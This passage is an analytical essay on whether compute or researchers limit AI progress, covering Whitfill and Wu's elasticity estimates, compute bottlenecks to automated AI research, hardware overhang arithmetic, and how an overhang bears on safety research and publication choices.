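Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If companies could easily substitute computation for researchers, they should have shifted strongly towards computation as it got cheaper relative to salaries. These four did, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

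But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research computation with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research computation divided by the computation in its main training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

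The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption made the number of frontier experiments constant. Training computation also appeared on both sides of their equation, so only headcounts determined the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with nine times as much computation going to experiments as to final training runs.

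The first result is flawed too, because it ignores the growing size of experiments. Both results rest on 27 observations and on headcounts that include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu drew no firm conclusion from them. A lone theorist shouldn't either, because the figures describe companies that already run many experiments, and a theorist who runs none is far outside that range.

Whitfill and Wu mainly wanted to know what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computation for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that software could then improve itself rapidly on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, millions of automated researchers could make up for the fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, they would spend most of their time waiting for results.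 One reader objected that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so both inputs would grow. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* proposes a different formula, but its most important unknown can't yet be measured either.

### When the hardware is already sufficient

The argument for theory can also start from the opposite assumption, that existing computers could already run a human-level system. In that case, we lack only the knowledge of how to build one. In *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a thread on a forum about brain-inspired AI, one participant calculated that a child hears fewer than 30 million words before learning to speak. At 32 bits per word, these fit in 120 megabytes. A cluster of 256 Nvidia chips has 20 terabytes of memory, so he concluded that people who worry about hardware are avoiding the real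 problem.

In early 2019, a member of the AGI mailing list made a similar argument. Self-driving cars still hit barriers after years of training on powerful servers, so he urged the others to forget deep learning and look for a radically new theory of mind. OpenAI published GPT-2 at about the same time, and much of the progress since has come from making similar systems larger. He was right that something was missing, but more computation supplied much of it.

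A lack of ideas is a weaker reason to choose theory than it seems, because when hardware is plentiful, experiments are easy to run and a researcher can find ideas by trying them. It is also suspicious that the advice is the same whether hardware is scarce or sufficient. If a researcher would choose theory either way, the value of N doesn't decide the choice.

People call the second situation a hardware overhang, where the available hardware could already run human-level systems but nobody has the software. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) describes two extremes. Brain-level hardware might produce human-level AI almost at once because the brain's algorithms are easy to find, or it might be basically irrelevant because they are hard to find. If they are hard to find, an overhang develops and grows for as long as the software is missing.

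Its size depends on the estimate for the brain. By arithmetic alone, Prometheus could run this many human-level systems:

| FLOP/s for each system | Systems running at once |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 150 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 15,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 |

Limited memory might reduce these numbers a great deal. If each system needed its own byte for every synapse, Prometheus could hold only about 60 to 600 systems. Identical copies could share most of that memory, as users of a language model do now, but copies that learned different things could not.

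Current methods create something like an overhang even without a long wait for software, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Grok 4's training, if spread over 100 days, would have used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The same hardware could run six million copies of a model that needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. Whoever first trains a human-level system this way will already own enough chips to run a very large workforce of copies.

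The main reason to want safety theory before the software exists is the possibility of a large hardware overhang. The time between the first working system and millions of copies could then be short, and researchers would have little opportunity to learn from small failures. MIRI's choice of problems makes most sense under that assumption. If hardware is the limit instead, early human-level systems will be few and expensive, and researchers will have more time to study them.

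The opposite policy is to build sooner so that less unused hardware accumulates. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in 2023 that, for this reason, a shorter path to AGI would probably make the transition slower and safer. The argument works only if building sooner doesn't also speed up chip production, but success with AI has been the main reason companies have bought more chips.

An overhang also changes which theory is safe to publish. A theory of how to build intelligence would be harmless for years if nobody had the hardware to use it, but in an overhang someone could use it immediately. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because work on understanding intelligence might help people build it. A theory of how to control an intelligent system carries less of that risk, although the two kinds of theory are hard to separate when both start from the question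 of how a mind could work.
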